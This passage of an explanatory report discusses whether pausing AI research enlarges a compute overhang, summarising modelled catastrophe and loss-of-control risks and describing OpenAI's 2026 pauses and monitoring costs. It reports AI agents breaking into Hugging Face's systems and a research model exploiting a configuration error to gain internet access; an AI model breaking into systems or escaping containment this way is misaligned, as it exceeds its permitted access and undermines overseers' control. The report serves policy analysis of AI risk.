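*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests that a pause could enlarge the overhang. In its simple model, pausing work on software efficiency when human-level AI is close can make the fastest part of takeoff much faster, because more AI researchers can run at the start. The results also support research that makes existing AI models more capable by using more compute when they run, which uses up some of the overhang early.

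Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, found in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that catching up quickly could even make a pause safer. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a more capable one. In the main scenario, a laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and has a 75% chance of losing control of it.

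Gan then considered a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research achieves nothing. The laboratory's compute quadruples during the pause, so it then gets through the later stages faster and spends fewer months with each dangerous model. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts later than about month 13, the chance rises, because the laboratory spends the year with a much more dangerous model in use. Pauses that move the freed compute into safety research lower the chance by 21 to 68 points across ten versions of Gan's model.

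These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, and they assume that a faster step is no more dangerous than a slow one. People who fear an overhang believe a faster step is more dangerous, and Gan accepts that, if so, a rapid catch-up could add risk. The model therefore shows what the disagreement depends on but does not resolve it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses were much smaller than any of these proposals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped some uses of its frontier models in research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

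A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, when it also said it had tightened security and barred internet access.

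Neither pause seems to have left many chips idle or slowed the supply of new ones. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, other models took up most of the compute. Its announcement that month put no limit on buying chips or building data centres, and Epoch AI was still reporting rapid growth in the world's chip supply in November. The chip stock grows by about 3% in 11 days at a rate of 2.5-fold a year, so these pauses were far too short to show whether a long one would enlarge the overhang.

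The safeguards may slightly reduce the number of copies. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference it covers. If every copy needed that much monitoring, the same chips could run about a sixth fewer copies.

The 2026 calls for a slower pace involve much longer delays. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support the tools needed to pace AI development. Amodei argued in September that slowing down could give safety work another year or two. The AI Futures Project estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, which limits how long the United States could pause alone. If the number of chips kept growing at the current rate, there would be about 2.5 times as many after a one-year pause and about six times as many after a two-year pause.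 *The scramble*, an essay on how to prepare for such a slowdown, asks whether an agreement would have to cover chip accumulation as well as AI research, and leaves the question open.
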